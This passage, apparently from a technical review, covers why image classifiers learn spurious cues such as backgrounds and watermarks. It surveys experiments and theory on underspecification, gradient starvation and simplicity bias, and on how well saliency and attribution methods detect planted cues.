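| 1/16 | 45.8% | 36.7% | 11.8% | 6.8% |

Accuracy fell from 72.4% in the easiest condition to 6.8% in the hardest. For centred objects, a random background lowered accuracy by about 17 percentage points when the object was largest and 34 when it was smallest. This would be expected if the network combines evidence from the object and the background, because a small object provides less evidence and leaves more of the background visible.

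The evidence that an object's position affects reliance on the background is weaker. Fatima and colleagues conclude that models rely heavily on the background when the object is small and far from the centre. Small objects were harder to recognise in the corner, but a random background lowered ResNet-50's accuracy by 30 points there, slightly less than in the centre. Small objects therefore seem to be harder to recognise in a corner whatever the background.

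Fatima and colleagues pasted whole rectangles, so each object kept a little of its old surroundings, and the visible edges may have confused the networks. These flaws can't easily explain why the background mattered more for small objects, since the rectangles were there on both kinds of background. This result means that tests like Xiao and colleagues', which keep objects at their usual size, may understate the background's effect in photos where most animals are far from the camera.

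### Models with equal scores that behave differently

All these tests evaluate particular trained models, and retraining can change the result even if the held-out score stays the same. D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified when this can happen.

Researchers trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet 50 times, changing only the random seed. Accuracy averaged 75.9% on the validation pictures, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points, and 19.7% on heavily pixelated versions, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A model's accuracy on the validation pictures barely predicted its accuracy on the pixelated ones.

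On ObjectNet, a collection of pictures of everyday objects in unusual settings and positions, the models' scores were much closer together, with a standard deviation of 0.2 points. But pairs of these models disagreed on an average of 51% of the ObjectNet pictures, compared with 25% of ordinary pictures from the same categories. Models with nearly the same score can therefore make different mistakes, even on out-of-distribution data. Larger models trained on far more data disagreed less, but still on 25% of the ObjectNet pictures.

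D'Amour and colleagues trained ten versions of a model that looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. The versions differed only in their random starting values. Their AUCs varied more on pictures from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test. Two versions estimated risk about equally reliably for the four familiar cameras, but their reliability differed markedly for the new one. There were only 287 pictures from the new camera, but a statistical test suggested that the small sample alone did not explain the extra variation (p = 0.007).

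A similar experiment on skin conditions gave a less certain result. The ten versions differed more in accuracy for particular skin types than in overall accuracy. Of the two skin types with the largest variation, chance could explain the variation for one (p = 0.29), while the variation for the other seemed more systematic (p = 0.03). D'Amour and colleagues call these results exploratory.

Models with higher held-out scores often perform better elsewhere too. But Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found several real datasets on which models with higher held-out scores did worse on out-of-distribution data. In such cases, a developer who chooses models by held-out score will miss the ones that perform best out of distribution. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, report that noisy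 data combined with features irrelevant to the label can produce this reversal. They add that it can also happen when a shortcut overshadows more complex but relevant features.

In *Corner Cases*, Fatima and colleagues compared a ResNet-50 trained without altered pictures with one trained with several kinds of random cropping, erasing and mixing. The second model was more accurate on unedited pictures (80.3% against 76.1%) but less accurate on large objects in the corner of a random background (36.4% against 46.6%).

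### What an average over changed data can hide

Out-of-distribution results are often reported as a single average, which can hide a failure just as a held-out average can. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) demonstrates this with coloured pictures of handwritten digits. The colour agrees with the label in most pictures in two test sets and disagrees in most pictures in the third. Standard methods do well on the first two sets but badly on the third.

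If a classifier uses only colour, its accuracy on each test set is the percentage of pictures in which the colour agrees with the label. If that percentage is 90%, 80% and 10% in the three sets, its average accuracy is 60%. Adding a fourth set with 70% agreement raises the average to 62.5%, although the classifier has not changed and still fails on the third set. The average depends partly on which test sets the researchers chose. A test at a new hospital could mislead in the same way if that hospital used the same token and had a similar rate of disease.

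Even an average over two groups can hide a large difference between them. In results on UrbanCars from *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026), a standard network was about 37% accurate on pictures where both cues were wrong. That figure averages urban and country cars. Accuracy was only 20.0% on the worse group, so it must have been about 54% on the other.

D'Amour and colleagues also recommend running counterfactual tests on many individual pictures. *Peel, Don't Whack* includes such a test for UrbanCars. Swapping only the background changed the standard network's label for 22.9% of the pictures, and swapping only the object changed it for 18.0%. Accuracy was 8.3 points lower on pictures where only the background was wrong. The background swap probably had a larger effect because it included pictures in which the object was already wrong, so the background was the only cue still supporting the correct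 label.

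## Why training favours the easier cue, 2018 to 2026

Swapping backgrounds can measure how much a network relies on a cue, but it doesn't explain why. In the cow and camel example, the background rule made fewer errors on the training data. But networks also rely on a cue when the target feature predicts the label equally well, and sometimes when it predicts the label better. A model with only two weights can show one reason for this.

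### Two features in a logistic regression

Suppose a classifier receives two numbers for each photograph, one describing the background and one describing the animal. The label y is +1 for a cow and −1 for a camel. In every training photograph, the background number is 3y and the animal number is y. Either number is enough to determine the label, but the background number is three times as large. Logistic regression multiplies each number by a weight and adds the results to get a score:

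$$s = w_b x_b + w_a x_a$$

A positive score means "cow" and a negative one "camel". The margin m = ys is positive when the answer is right, and the loss is log(1 + e^(−m)). Each step of gradient descent, with a step size of η, changes the two weights by

$$(\Delta w_b, \Delta w_a) = \eta \, \frac{1}{1+e^{m}} \, (3, 1)$$

The background's input value is 3 and the animal's is 1, so each training step adds three times as much to the background weight as to the animal weight. If both weights start at zero, they stay in the ratio 3 to 1. When the animal weight is k, the background weight is 3k and the margin is 3 × 3k + 1 × k = 10k. The background supplies nine tenths of the margin because its input value and its weight are both three times as large.

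For a cow on sand, the background number changes sign, so the score is k − 9k = −8k and the classifier answers "camel", however long it was trained. If the background number is zero, as on a plain grey backdrop, the score is k and the answer is right. The classifier has learned to use the animal, but gives it less weight than the background.

### How the cue uses up the error signal

The fraction 1/(1 + e^m) is the probability that the classifier assigns to the wrong label. It starts at one half and falls below 0.7% when the margin m reaches 5. Once the classifier has used the background to fit the examples, both weights almost stop growing. With a step size of 0.1, the animal weight reaches 0.69 after 1,000 steps. Without the background number, the same training would bring it to 4.57. The animal is equally informative in both cases, but the background removes most of the error that would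 have increased the animal weight.

*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this effect "gradient starvation", in a setting where frequent features slow the learning of rare ones. In *Gradient Starvation* (2020), Pezeshki and colleagues defined it more generally, so that one feature starves another if strengthening the first lowers the trained network's response to the second. They proved that, in networks so wide that they behave almost like linear models, this happens when two features of unequal strength overlap in the training examples.

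They illustrate the problem with a chess book in which a red arrow marks the best move in every position. A network that learns to follow the arrows gets every position in the book right, so it has no errors left from which to learn chess. They see the failure to learn chess as the problem, and think learning the arrows as well would do no harm.

To test this account, Pezeshki and colleagues added a penalty on large outputs, which stops training from pushing the margin ever higher through one feature. The task was to tell the handwritten digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. The digit's colour agreed with the label in 80% to 90% of the training pictures but in only 10% of the test pictures. Test accuracy was 23.7% for a standard network and 68.4% for one trained with the penalty. Both networks followed the colour on pictures that contained only colour, so the penalised network had kept the cue but had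 also learned the shapes well enough to outweigh it.

The experiment is a poor test of starvation alone. A quarter of the labels were deliberately wrong, so shape could predict at most 75% of them, fewer than colour predicted in training. Even without starvation, the standard network could have fitted the training labels better by relying on colour than on shape. Pezeshki and colleagues also chose the training settings with access to the test data, as was usual for this task.

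### Networks that ignore a more complex feature

A cue can also have an advantage because it is simpler. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, measured simplicity by how many straight pieces the boundary between the labels needs. Their simplest feature needs only one threshold, with high values meaning one label and low values the other. For a more complex feature, the labels alternate across five or seven bands of values. Both kinds of feature could predict the label perfectly.

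Researchers tested which features a trained network used by shuffling a feature's values among the examples, so that it no longer predicted the label. When they shuffled the simple feature, the networks did no better than guessing. Shuffling all the complex features at once did not change accuracy, even when there were 249 of them and only one simple feature. Networks trained without the simple feature reached 100% accuracy, so they were able to learn the complex ones.

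Image networks also relied on the easier cue and ignored the harder one. In one experiment, each image had a handwritten digit in its top half and a vehicle in its bottom half, with 0 always paired with a car and 1 with a truck. Four widely used networks reached 100% accuracy, and shuffling the bottom halves had no effect on their answers. Yet one of the four could tell cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy when it was trained on the vehicle images alone.

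In another experiment, the simple feature could predict only 95% of the labels, while each complex feature could predict all of them. The networks still used only the simple feature, and were 94% to 95% accurate on new examples. They were 98% to almost 100% accurate on the training examples, so they must have memorised many of the examples it could not predict. The shortcut lowered accuracy on new examples, whereas the background rule for cows and camels raised it. A developer would not have noticed the loss without knowing that higher accuracy was possible.

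Shah and colleagues also proved a version of the result for a small network given one simple feature and one three-band feature. After training, the weights on the simple feature are larger by a factor that grows roughly with the square root of the number of inputs. However, the evidence comes from artificial data, and these experiments did not test their hypothesis that real cues such as backgrounds are simple in the same sense.

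Gradient descent may not be the only cause. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) describes work in which methods that do not follow gradients also found simple solutions. In an example of the kind Shah's team used, the parameter settings that gave the simple solution filled about a million times more volume than those that gave the complex one, so even a random search would usually find the simple solution first.

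### Why a larger network can do worse on the exceptions

Real collections usually contain exceptions, such as cows on sand. A network with enough parameters to fit every training photograph can either learn to recognise the animal or follow the background and memorise each exception.

Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) followed up the Waterbirds work in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*. They trained networks of different widths to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities. They gave every group the same total weight in the loss, so the few blond men counted as much as the many blond women. The narrowest network mislabelled 12.4% of its worst group in training and 25.6% on the test set. The widest networks made no training errors but mislabelled more than 60% of the worst group on the test set, although their average test error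 was lower than the narrowest network's.

Sagawa and colleagues attribute this to training's tendency to find the solution that requires memorising the fewest examples. In the collection of 1,000 cow and camel photographs, the background rule is wrong on 50 and the animal rule on 100, so a network that fits every photograph has to memorise half as many if it follows the background. If the developer cuts each of the four groups to 25 photographs, the background rule is wrong on 50 of the remaining 100 and the animal rule on only 10, so following the animal then requires less memorisation.

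In experiments, wider networks did better on the worst-performing group when the team discarded photographs until the groups were equal in size. In a simulation, extra parameters also stopped hurting performance when the cue carried no information about the label.

Giving more weight to the rare groups does not have the same effect. Once a network fits every example, all the losses are close to zero, so multiplying some of them by a large number changes little. Extra size did harm only when the team weighted the groups equally in this way. With ordinary training to minimise average error, networks of every size did badly on the worst group.

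### The target feature is often encoded but carries too little weight

A network whose answers don't depend on the animal may still represent it internally. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) trained networks on versions of Waterbirds in which the background matched the bird in 50%, 95% or 100% of the pictures. They tested them on ordinary pictures and on pictures with a plain grey background. The table shows worst-group accuracy.

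| Background matched the bird in training | Ordinary test pictures | Grey background |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |

The network in the bottom row was given no pictures of waterbirds on land during this training, and it failed on most pictures in its worst group. When the background was removed, it recognised birds almost as well as the network trained on balanced pictures. Kirichenko and colleagues also found that the network's score for a picture was close to the sum of its scores for the background alone and the bird alone. The two-feature classifier adds scores in the same way, and it also gives the right answer when the background is blank.

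These networks had been trained on ImageNet before Waterbirds, so much of what they learned about birds may have come from ImageNet. To check this, the researchers also trained smaller networks from scratch on two-part pictures like those of Shah's team. The top half showed a 0 or 1, which served as the cue, and the bottom half showed another digit, an item of clothing, or a car or truck. When the cue always matched the label in training, the networks classified 0% of their worst group correctly.

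The researchers then trained a logistic regression to identify the bottom half from the output of the network's final convolutional layer, using equal numbers of examples from each group. For digits and clothing, the regression was highly accurate even though the network had scored zero. For cars and trucks, it worked well only if the cue had failed in at least 1% of the training pictures. The two teams' results are compatible because a network can encode a feature without using it in its answers.

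The argument that self-explanation cannot reveal the cue includes the claim that a model may not distinguish the cue from the target feature. These experiments suggest that a model usually does, unless the cue never fails in training and the target feature is much harder to learn. Kirichenko and colleagues cite other artificial examples in which networks failed to represent a predictive feature, so the claim holds in some cases.

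A model can encode a distinction without being able to report it. The researchers could read out the bottom half of the picture because they trained a new classifier on correctly labelled examples. Retraining only the last layer in this way can also produce a better classifier. A component that writes explanations would need training examples that connect the internal features to the right words. It would also have to report how much weight each feature had in the decision, because both features are present whichever one decided the label.

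### How many exceptions a network needs

The example of the cars and trucks suggests that even a few exceptions can make a large difference. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) examined this mathematically in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*. In their task, the label depends on whether two yes-or-no inputs are the same or different. Neither input alone predicts the label, so a network has to learn how they combine. A third input is the cue, which usually matches the label.

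One proof shows that if exceptions are rare enough, a small nonlinear network learns the cue first, exponentially fast, and the cue then suppresses learning of the combination. Accuracy on the exceptions approaches zero as the number of inputs grows. This happens even with about as many examples as would be enough to learn the combination without the cue.

A larger share of exceptions can change the outcome. In a simplified analysis of one neuron, LaBonte and Muthukumar found that the margin from the cue stops growing at

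$$\gamma^{*} = \log\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda}$$

where λ is the share of exceptions. If it is 5%, the margin stops at log 19, or about 2.9, which corresponds to a confidence of 95%. At that point the exceptions, which the network gets badly wrong, push the cue's weight down as hard as the other examples push it up. The remaining error lets the target feature grow at a rate of 2λ(1 − λ)γ*. This rate is about 0.28 with 5% exceptions and 0.09 with 1%, so the target feature grows about three times more slowly in the second case.

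In their simulations, networks given enough exceptions eventually learned the combination. They used different neurons for it than for the cue, and they did not forget the cue. *Complexity Matters* (2024) had already reported both findings in experiments, and found that simpler or stronger cues slow the learning of the target feature. A proof for whole networks exists only for the case where exceptions are very rare.

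Exceptions may also fail to help because each one differs from the next. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, treat the training data as clusters, which could be groups such as cows on grass and cows on sand. They calculate how much weight a trained linear network gives to the direction of each cluster. If the clusters' centres lie at right angles and at distance 1 from the origin, the size of the weight is

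$$w = \frac{\pi}{v + \pi}$$

where π is the cluster's share of the data and v is the average variance within clusters. If v is 1, a cluster with 47.5% of the data gets a weight of 0.32, while one with 2.5% gets 0.024, about 13 times less. If v is 0.001, the weights are almost equal, at 1.00 and 0.96. The rarity of a group therefore matters most when its members vary a lot, as photographs do.

Lim and colleagues also show that the imbalance can persist under the penalty that Pezeshki's team proposed, so a margin that keeps growing cannot be the only cause. In the two-feature classifier, for example, every training photograph changes the two weights in the ratio 3 to 1, and a penalty on the output would shrink both weights without changing that ratio.

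The amount of data also affects which cue a model learns. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) compares training to finding the shortest description of the labels. The length of a description is the bits needed to describe the rule plus the bits needed to correct its predictions for each example. Suppose the background rule takes 100 bits to describe and the animal rule takes 1,000, but the background rule needs 0.3 more bits of correction per photograph. The animal rule gives the shorter description once there are more than 3,000 photographs.

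More training data can shift a classifier from the cue to the target feature only if the target feature predicts the label better. In the original cow and camel collection, the background is the better predictor, so more photographs of the same kind would never favour classifying by the animal. A preference for simple rules can protect a classifier when the cue is complex. Marty and colleagues put many different watermarks on pictures of digits, so that a network could exploit them only by memorising the patterns. Their theory predicts that the network will use the digit's shape until it has enough data to make learning the watermarks worthwhile. In their experiments, networks switched between features much as the theory predicted.

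### Predictive features that people cannot see

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that predictive patterns people cannot see are real features of the data, and that the preference for recognising an animal by its ears is a human one. The work described above instead treats the use of a cue as a failure of training. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves a related result, a trade-off between a model's reliance on a cue and its error on data from the same source as the training data.

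Ilyas and colleagues studied adversarial examples, which are inputs changed too slightly for people to notice but enough to make a classifier give the wrong label. They made small changes to each training picture in CIFAR-10, a collection with ten categories, until a standard network assigned it a different, randomly chosen label, and then relabelled the picture to match. To a person, the new collection looked like ordinary photographs with random labels, such as a dog labelled "cat".

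A network trained only on this collection was 63.3% accurate on unaltered test pictures, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for a network trained on the original collection. In a second version, all pictures of a given category got the same incorrect label, so the visible features were consistently paired with the wrong category. The network trained on these pictures was still 43.7% accurate. The invisible changes must therefore have contained patterns that also help to classify real photographs.

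Unlike snow or a copyright tag, these patterns continue to predict the label in new photographs from the same source, and they need not be accidents of the collection. The experiment does not show that they would hold in photographs from other places, so it does not make the background a good reason to answer "cow". *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) accepts that the patterns are useful for prediction, but also recounts an experiment in which people did well above chance at guessing the labels that computers had assigned to adversarial images. People and networks may differ less in what they can recognise than the CIFAR-10 result suggests.

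In the cow and camel example, "the ground is sand" is a faithful explanation of the shortcut that anyone can understand. But if a decision depends on a faint pattern spread across the picture, there may be no everyday word for it. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that as long as models rely on such patterns, their explanations cannot be both faithful and meaningful to people, and that developers would have to change the training to get both.

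## Checking whether attribution methods find cues nobody suspects, 2018 to 2026

The early successes with snow and a copyright tag do not show whether heatmaps reliably expose cues that users have no reason to expect, or whether models always rely on the patches that heatmaps highlight. To find out, researchers need models whose real cues they know, so from 2018 onwards they scrambled networks and planted cues.

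### Heatmaps that barely depend on the network

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) reasoned that if a heatmap explains what a network has learned, it should at least change when the network loses that learning. They took Inception v3, an image network trained on ImageNet, and replaced its weights with random numbers block by block, in 17 steps from the output back to the input. After each step, they compared the new heatmaps with the originals.

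The simplest attribution method uses the gradient, which measures how much the score for a label would change if each pixel changed slightly. For a model with two weights, f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the gradient is the pair of weights, so changing the weights changes the explanation. When the researchers randomised layers of the large network, its gradient heatmaps also changed, as did those of Grad-CAM, which makes a similar calculation at the last convolutional layer. But guided backpropagation, which discards negative values as it passes the gradient back through the network, gave almost the same heatmaps however many layers they randomised.

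Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. It adds up gradients along a path from a blank picture to the photograph, then multiplies the sum by the difference between the two pictures. Randomising several blocks of the network left the outline of a bird visible in the heatmap, but the pattern of positive and negative values no longer resembled the original. The outline remained because the multiplication copies the picture's own structure into the heatmap. In simple networks, one version of layer-wise relevance propagation amounts to the same kind of multiplication.

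The team also trained networks on shuffled labels. These networks memorised more than 95% of their training examples but did no better than chance on new ones. For a handwritten zero, guided backpropagation still highlighted most of the digit. An edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness without using a network, produced pictures strikingly similar to some of the heatmaps.

The results of these checks depend on the pictures used. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) describes a version with two objects in each picture, such as a digit and a shape, and a separate network trained to label each object. The heatmaps highlighted the object that determined the label and differed from those of a random network. Guided backpropagation passed this version. When a picture contains only one object, a good heatmap and an edge detector may highlight much the same pixels, so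 failing the original check doesn't prove that a method is useless. A heatmap can also change with the weights and still miss the cue, so passing the check doesn't prove much either.

### Planted cues with a known answer

Researchers can score a heatmap only if they know what the model used, and planting a cue does not guarantee that they do. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2021) re-examined an earlier test in which dogs and birds always appeared on particular backgrounds. A network trained on those pictures was highly accurate when shown only the background, but also when shown only the animal, so nobody could tell which one a correct heatmap should highlight.

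They solved this by first making the real features less predictive of the label. They kept each label with probability r and flipped it otherwise, so a network that ignores the planted cue has an expected accuracy of at most r or 1 − r, whichever is larger. With r at 0.5, the labels are random. If every picture with one of the two labels then gets a watermark, a network that scores 95% must be using the watermark.

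Zhou and colleagues did this with photographs of easily confused bird species. They used five cues (a watermark, blurring, brightness changes, colour shifts and pixel noise) and trained 100 networks, 70% of which exceeded 95% accuracy. A correct heatmap for those networks should place nearly all its weight where the cue can appear.

None of the five methods they tested, including LIME, did so consistently. SHAP performed best. It estimates a feature's contribution by averaging its effect over many combinations of the other features. When the region covered 40% of the picture, SHAP placed an average of 69% of its weight there, compared with 40% for a random heatmap. SHAP also put more weight on larger watermarks, although people need the most help with cues that are hard to see.

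The methods were often better at showing the presence of a watermark than its absence. A network can assign a picture to the other species because the picture has no watermark, but then there is nothing for the heatmap to highlight. A user might conclude that the network recognised the bird.

Researchers gave beer reviews random labels, then changed every "a", "an" and "the" to "the" in positive reviews and "a" in negative ones. A text classifier reached 97% accuracy, so it must have used these words. Some researchers explain a network's predictions by its attention weights, which set how much each word contributes to its summary of the text. The articles received 8.6% of the attention, little more than their 7.9% share of the words. Models that select words and predict from those alone did much better, and most picked out the articles almost perfectly. But when half of each review contained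 articles unrelated to the label, the models sometimes selected those too.

Zhou and colleagues recommend that before explaining a real model, developers train one that has to use a known cue and check whether their method finds it. This test can rule out a bad method with little effort, but it only covers the kinds of cue that developers think of planting.

### When the user does not know the cue

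In a 2022 study, Adebayo and colleagues imagine an engineer who receives a model for grading knee arthritis and has not been told that it relies on a hospital tag in the X-rays.

The study covered three tasks: estimating bone age from hand X-rays, grading arthritis from knee X-rays, and recognising ten dog breeds. The planted cues were a hospital tag, vertical stripes, and a blurred background. In training, each cue appeared with one label, such as "pre-puberty" for the hand X-rays.

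To confirm that a model relied on a cue, the researchers took pictures the model had not assigned to the cue's label, added the cue, and counted how many switched to that label. This test used no explanations. They classed a model as defective if more than 85% switched, and as normal if fewer than 10% switched for every cue and every label.

They then compared heatmaps using a standard measure of how similar two images look. As a rule of thumb, they treated scores of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate, and above 0.75 as high. The table shows how closely the heatmaps matched an ideal map marking only the cue. All the pictures contained the cue, including those given to models that did not use it.

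| Method | Hands, model relies on tag | Hands, model ignores tag | Hands, model relies on blur | Dogs, model relies on tag | Dogs, model ignores tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.21 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad (gradients averaged over noisy copies) | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.20 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.19 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.13 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

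The methods could find the tag but not the blur, even when compared with an ideal map that the engineer would not have. They may handle blur badly because it is a relation between neighbouring pixels, while a gradient describes the effect of changing single pixels.

The false alarms are just as serious. On the dog photographs, heatmaps for models that ignored the tag matched the ideal map almost as well as heatmaps for models that relied on it. With the plain gradient, the heatmaps for models that ignored the tag matched better. A user who saw the tag highlighted could not have told which kind of model produced the heatmap. Guided backpropagation had the highest scores for the tag with both kinds of model. This fits the 2018 finding that it behaves much like an edge detector, since a printed tag has many sharp edges.

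The researchers also imitated the engineer's situation by comparing the heatmaps of defective and normal models on pictures without the cue. They concluded that the heatmaps would not alert her. The guided backpropagation results clearly support this, because the two sets of heatmaps were fairly similar (0.64 to 0.75 across the tasks with the tag). The other methods produced heatmaps that did differ, with a similarity of only 0.32 to 0.42. But the engineer has no normal model for comparison, and two normal models might also differ because of their random starting weights.

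### Concepts, training examples and human judges

The 2022 study also tested two kinds of explanation that do not use heatmaps. One, concept activation, starts with a set of pictures that share a property, such as a hospital tag. A linear classifier learns to separate the network's internal values for these pictures from its values for others, which gives a direction inside the network that represents the property. The method then measures how much a label's score changes with a small step in that direction.

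The method exposed the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them, and it raised few false alarms, but it did not expose the blur. When they tested only medical concepts, such as the wrist and the finger joints, the results for defective and normal models were statistically indistinguishable. A user therefore has to think of the hospital tag and collect pictures of it before the method can detect it.

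An existing method proposes concepts automatically by cutting pictures into segments. Adebayo and colleagues found that the segmentation isolated the tag in only a quarter of the examples they tried, and that it did not work for the stripes or the blur.

Training-example ranking orders the training pictures by how much each one affected the model's output for a given test picture. It estimates how much the loss on the test picture would change if a training picture counted for more. When the test picture had a tag, the top of a defective model's list contained more tagged pictures. This is a useful clue for someone who chose to examine a tagged picture and notices the tags. The list can also give false reassurance, because a common measure of its quality, the share of top-ranked pictures with the correct label, rose when the model was defective.

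Two hundred people then judged dog-breed models using one kind of explanation or none. About half had trained a machine-learning model before. The researchers told some participants about possible spurious cues. Each person rated how likely they were to recommend the model for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The table gives the median ratings.

| Explanation | Normal model, not told | Normal model, told | Defective model, not told | Defective model, told |
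|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad heatmaps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept activation | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

People clearly rejected the defective models only when they had been warned and were shown concept activation explanations. The median rating for defective models was a point lower with heatmaps than without any explanation, but it was still 3, which is neutral, and a cautious hospital would want a clearer rejection.

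### Highlighting an input that has nothing to do with the label

In the false alarms described so far, a heatmap highlighted something the model ignored. Another kind occurs when a heatmap highlights an input that the model uses but that is unrelated to the label.

Suppose each photograph has a translucent watermark whose brightness n varies at random around zero. A classifier receives two numbers. One is the brightness of the animal seen through the watermark, x₁ = y + n, where y is +1 for a cow and −1 for a camel. The other is the brightness of the watermark next to the animal, x₂ = n. The watermark is equally bright, on average, for cows and camels, so x₂ alone gives no better than a 50% chance of the right answer. If n follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 3, x₁ alone is right about 63% of the time. But the rule

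$$s = x_1 - x_2 = (y + n) - n = y$$

is always right. Here is what happens for two photographs of cows if an attribution method multiplies each input by its weight:

| Watermark | x₁ | x₂ | Contribution of x₁ | Contribution of x₂ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| n = 3 | 4 | 3 | +4 | −3 | 1 |
| n = −3 | −2 | −3 | −2 | +3 | 1 |

The classifier has no shortcut, even though the watermark seems to be the only evidence for "cow" in the bottom row. Making the watermark itself brighter would raise both numbers equally, so the score would stay at 1. The heatmap describes the formula correctly, because changing x₂ alone would change the score. But a developer who saw the heatmap and removed x₂ would cut the classifier's accuracy from 100% to 63%.

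Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, call such an input a suppressor and cite work on the effect going back to 1974. A highlighted patch therefore can't establish a spurious correlation by itself. One also has to check whether the patch is associated with the label in the data. Counterfactual tests can also mislead, because editing x₂ without x₁ would make the classifier look as if it relied on a shortcut.

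### What the same attribution can conceal

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved a more general limit. It applies to methods that satisfy two conditions, as SHAP and integrated gradients do. Such a method is complete, meaning that its scores φ add up to the difference between the model's output for the input x and its average output for a baseline, such as a black picture or the training data:

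$$\sum_j \phi_j = f(x) - \mathbb{E}_{X\sim\mu}\,f(X)$$

The method is also linear, so if a model adds up a separate function of each feature, each feature gets the score it would get on its own.

Two models whose only feature is the opacity of a watermark illustrate the problem. The opacity is 0.5 in the photograph and 0 in the baseline. Model A's output rises from 0 to 0.6 as the opacity rises to 0.3, then stays flat. Model B's output stays at 0 until the opacity reaches 0.4, then climbs steeply, passing 0.6 at an opacity of 0.5. Completeness requires a score of 0.6 for the watermark in both models, but a slight change in the photograph's opacity would leave A's output unchanged and alter B's considerably.

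Bilodeau and colleagues proved that this can happen for any two ways in which a model might respond to a feature near its present value. For every attribution score, there is a model with the one behaviour and a model with the other. Suppose someone uses the score to decide whether a model is sensitive to small changes in the feature. Let sensitivity be the guaranteed probability of flagging a sensitive model, and specificity the guaranteed probability of clearing an insensitive one. Then

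$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

which is no better than ignoring the score and tossing a coin.

The proof assumes that the feature varies continuously around its current value and that the baseline includes values outside the range of changes in question. It also assumes that the models considered are flexible enough to combine any chosen behaviour near the input with simple piecewise-linear behaviour elsewhere, as neural networks of reasonable size generally are. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) presents an impossibility result for much simpler functions with only one group of correlated features, and proposes scoring groups of features instead.

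The guarantee has to hold for every possible model, including some that training might never produce. To see whether the problem arises in practice, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to chance in almost every case. The gradient and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but all the methods were near chance on images. The image test is weak evidence about watermarks, though, because the researchers treated each pixel as a separate feature, and a watermark covers many pixels.

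The theorem also concerns small changes, whereas a developer looking for a shortcut often wants to know what would happen if the watermark were removed. In the one-feature example, the score of 0.6 is exactly the effect of removing the watermark in both models. When several features interact, completeness no longer guarantees that a feature's score equals the effect of removing it.

Bilodeau and colleagues suggest a direct alternative, which is to change the feature many times and look at the output. Suppose the model's output never changes by more than L per unit of change in the feature. The chance of detecting a change of at least ε within a range δ after n random tries is

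$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^{n}$$

With L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, five tries give a 92% chance. But the number of tries needed grows exponentially with the number of features, and ten pixels need about 20,000. The test is practical for a whole watermark only if someone adds or removes the watermark as a single feature, which requires them to suspect it first.

### One watermark in three training collections

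In February 2026, Clark and colleagues tested whether heatmaps reflect what a network has learned about a watermark. They made three training sets from the same 9,600 photographs of cats and dogs. In the first, a translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats. In the second, it appeared on half of each, so it carried no information about the label. The third had no watermarks.

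Networks trained on the 80/20 collection relied on the watermark. Their AUC was 0.92 on test pictures with the same mix but 0.79 when the watermark was equally common on cats and dogs. Networks trained on the balanced collection scored 0.89 on both. If heatmaps show what a network has learned, they should put clearly more weight on the watermark for the 80/20 networks than for the networks trained on the balanced collection.

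All five attribution methods gave the watermarked area roughly twice the picture's average weight per pixel, whichever collection the network was trained on. The weight was highest for networks trained without any watermarks. Among the 80/20 and balanced networks, the presence of a watermark in the test picture accounted for 61% to 70% of the variation in the ratio of watermark weight to average weight, depending on the method, while the choice of training collection accounted for 2% to 3%.

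The brightness of the watermark seems to explain much of this result. When the researchers stored the same pictures with high numbers for dark pixels instead of bright ones, the networks were about as accurate as before, but two of the methods, including one version of relevance propagation, gave the watermarked area less weight than the same area without a watermark. In a similar experiment on the lightness of whole pictures, the results of most methods again depended much more on the test picture than on the training collection.

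This seriously challenges the usual reading of the horse case, because Clark and colleagues used relevance propagation with the same settings that had highlighted the copyright tag. Lapuschkin and colleagues had confirmed the shortcut by removing and adding the tag, so the challenge doesn't overturn the finding itself. On the same horse photograph, the heatmap for their neural network had highlighted the horse and rider, so the tag's visibility can't be the whole explanation.

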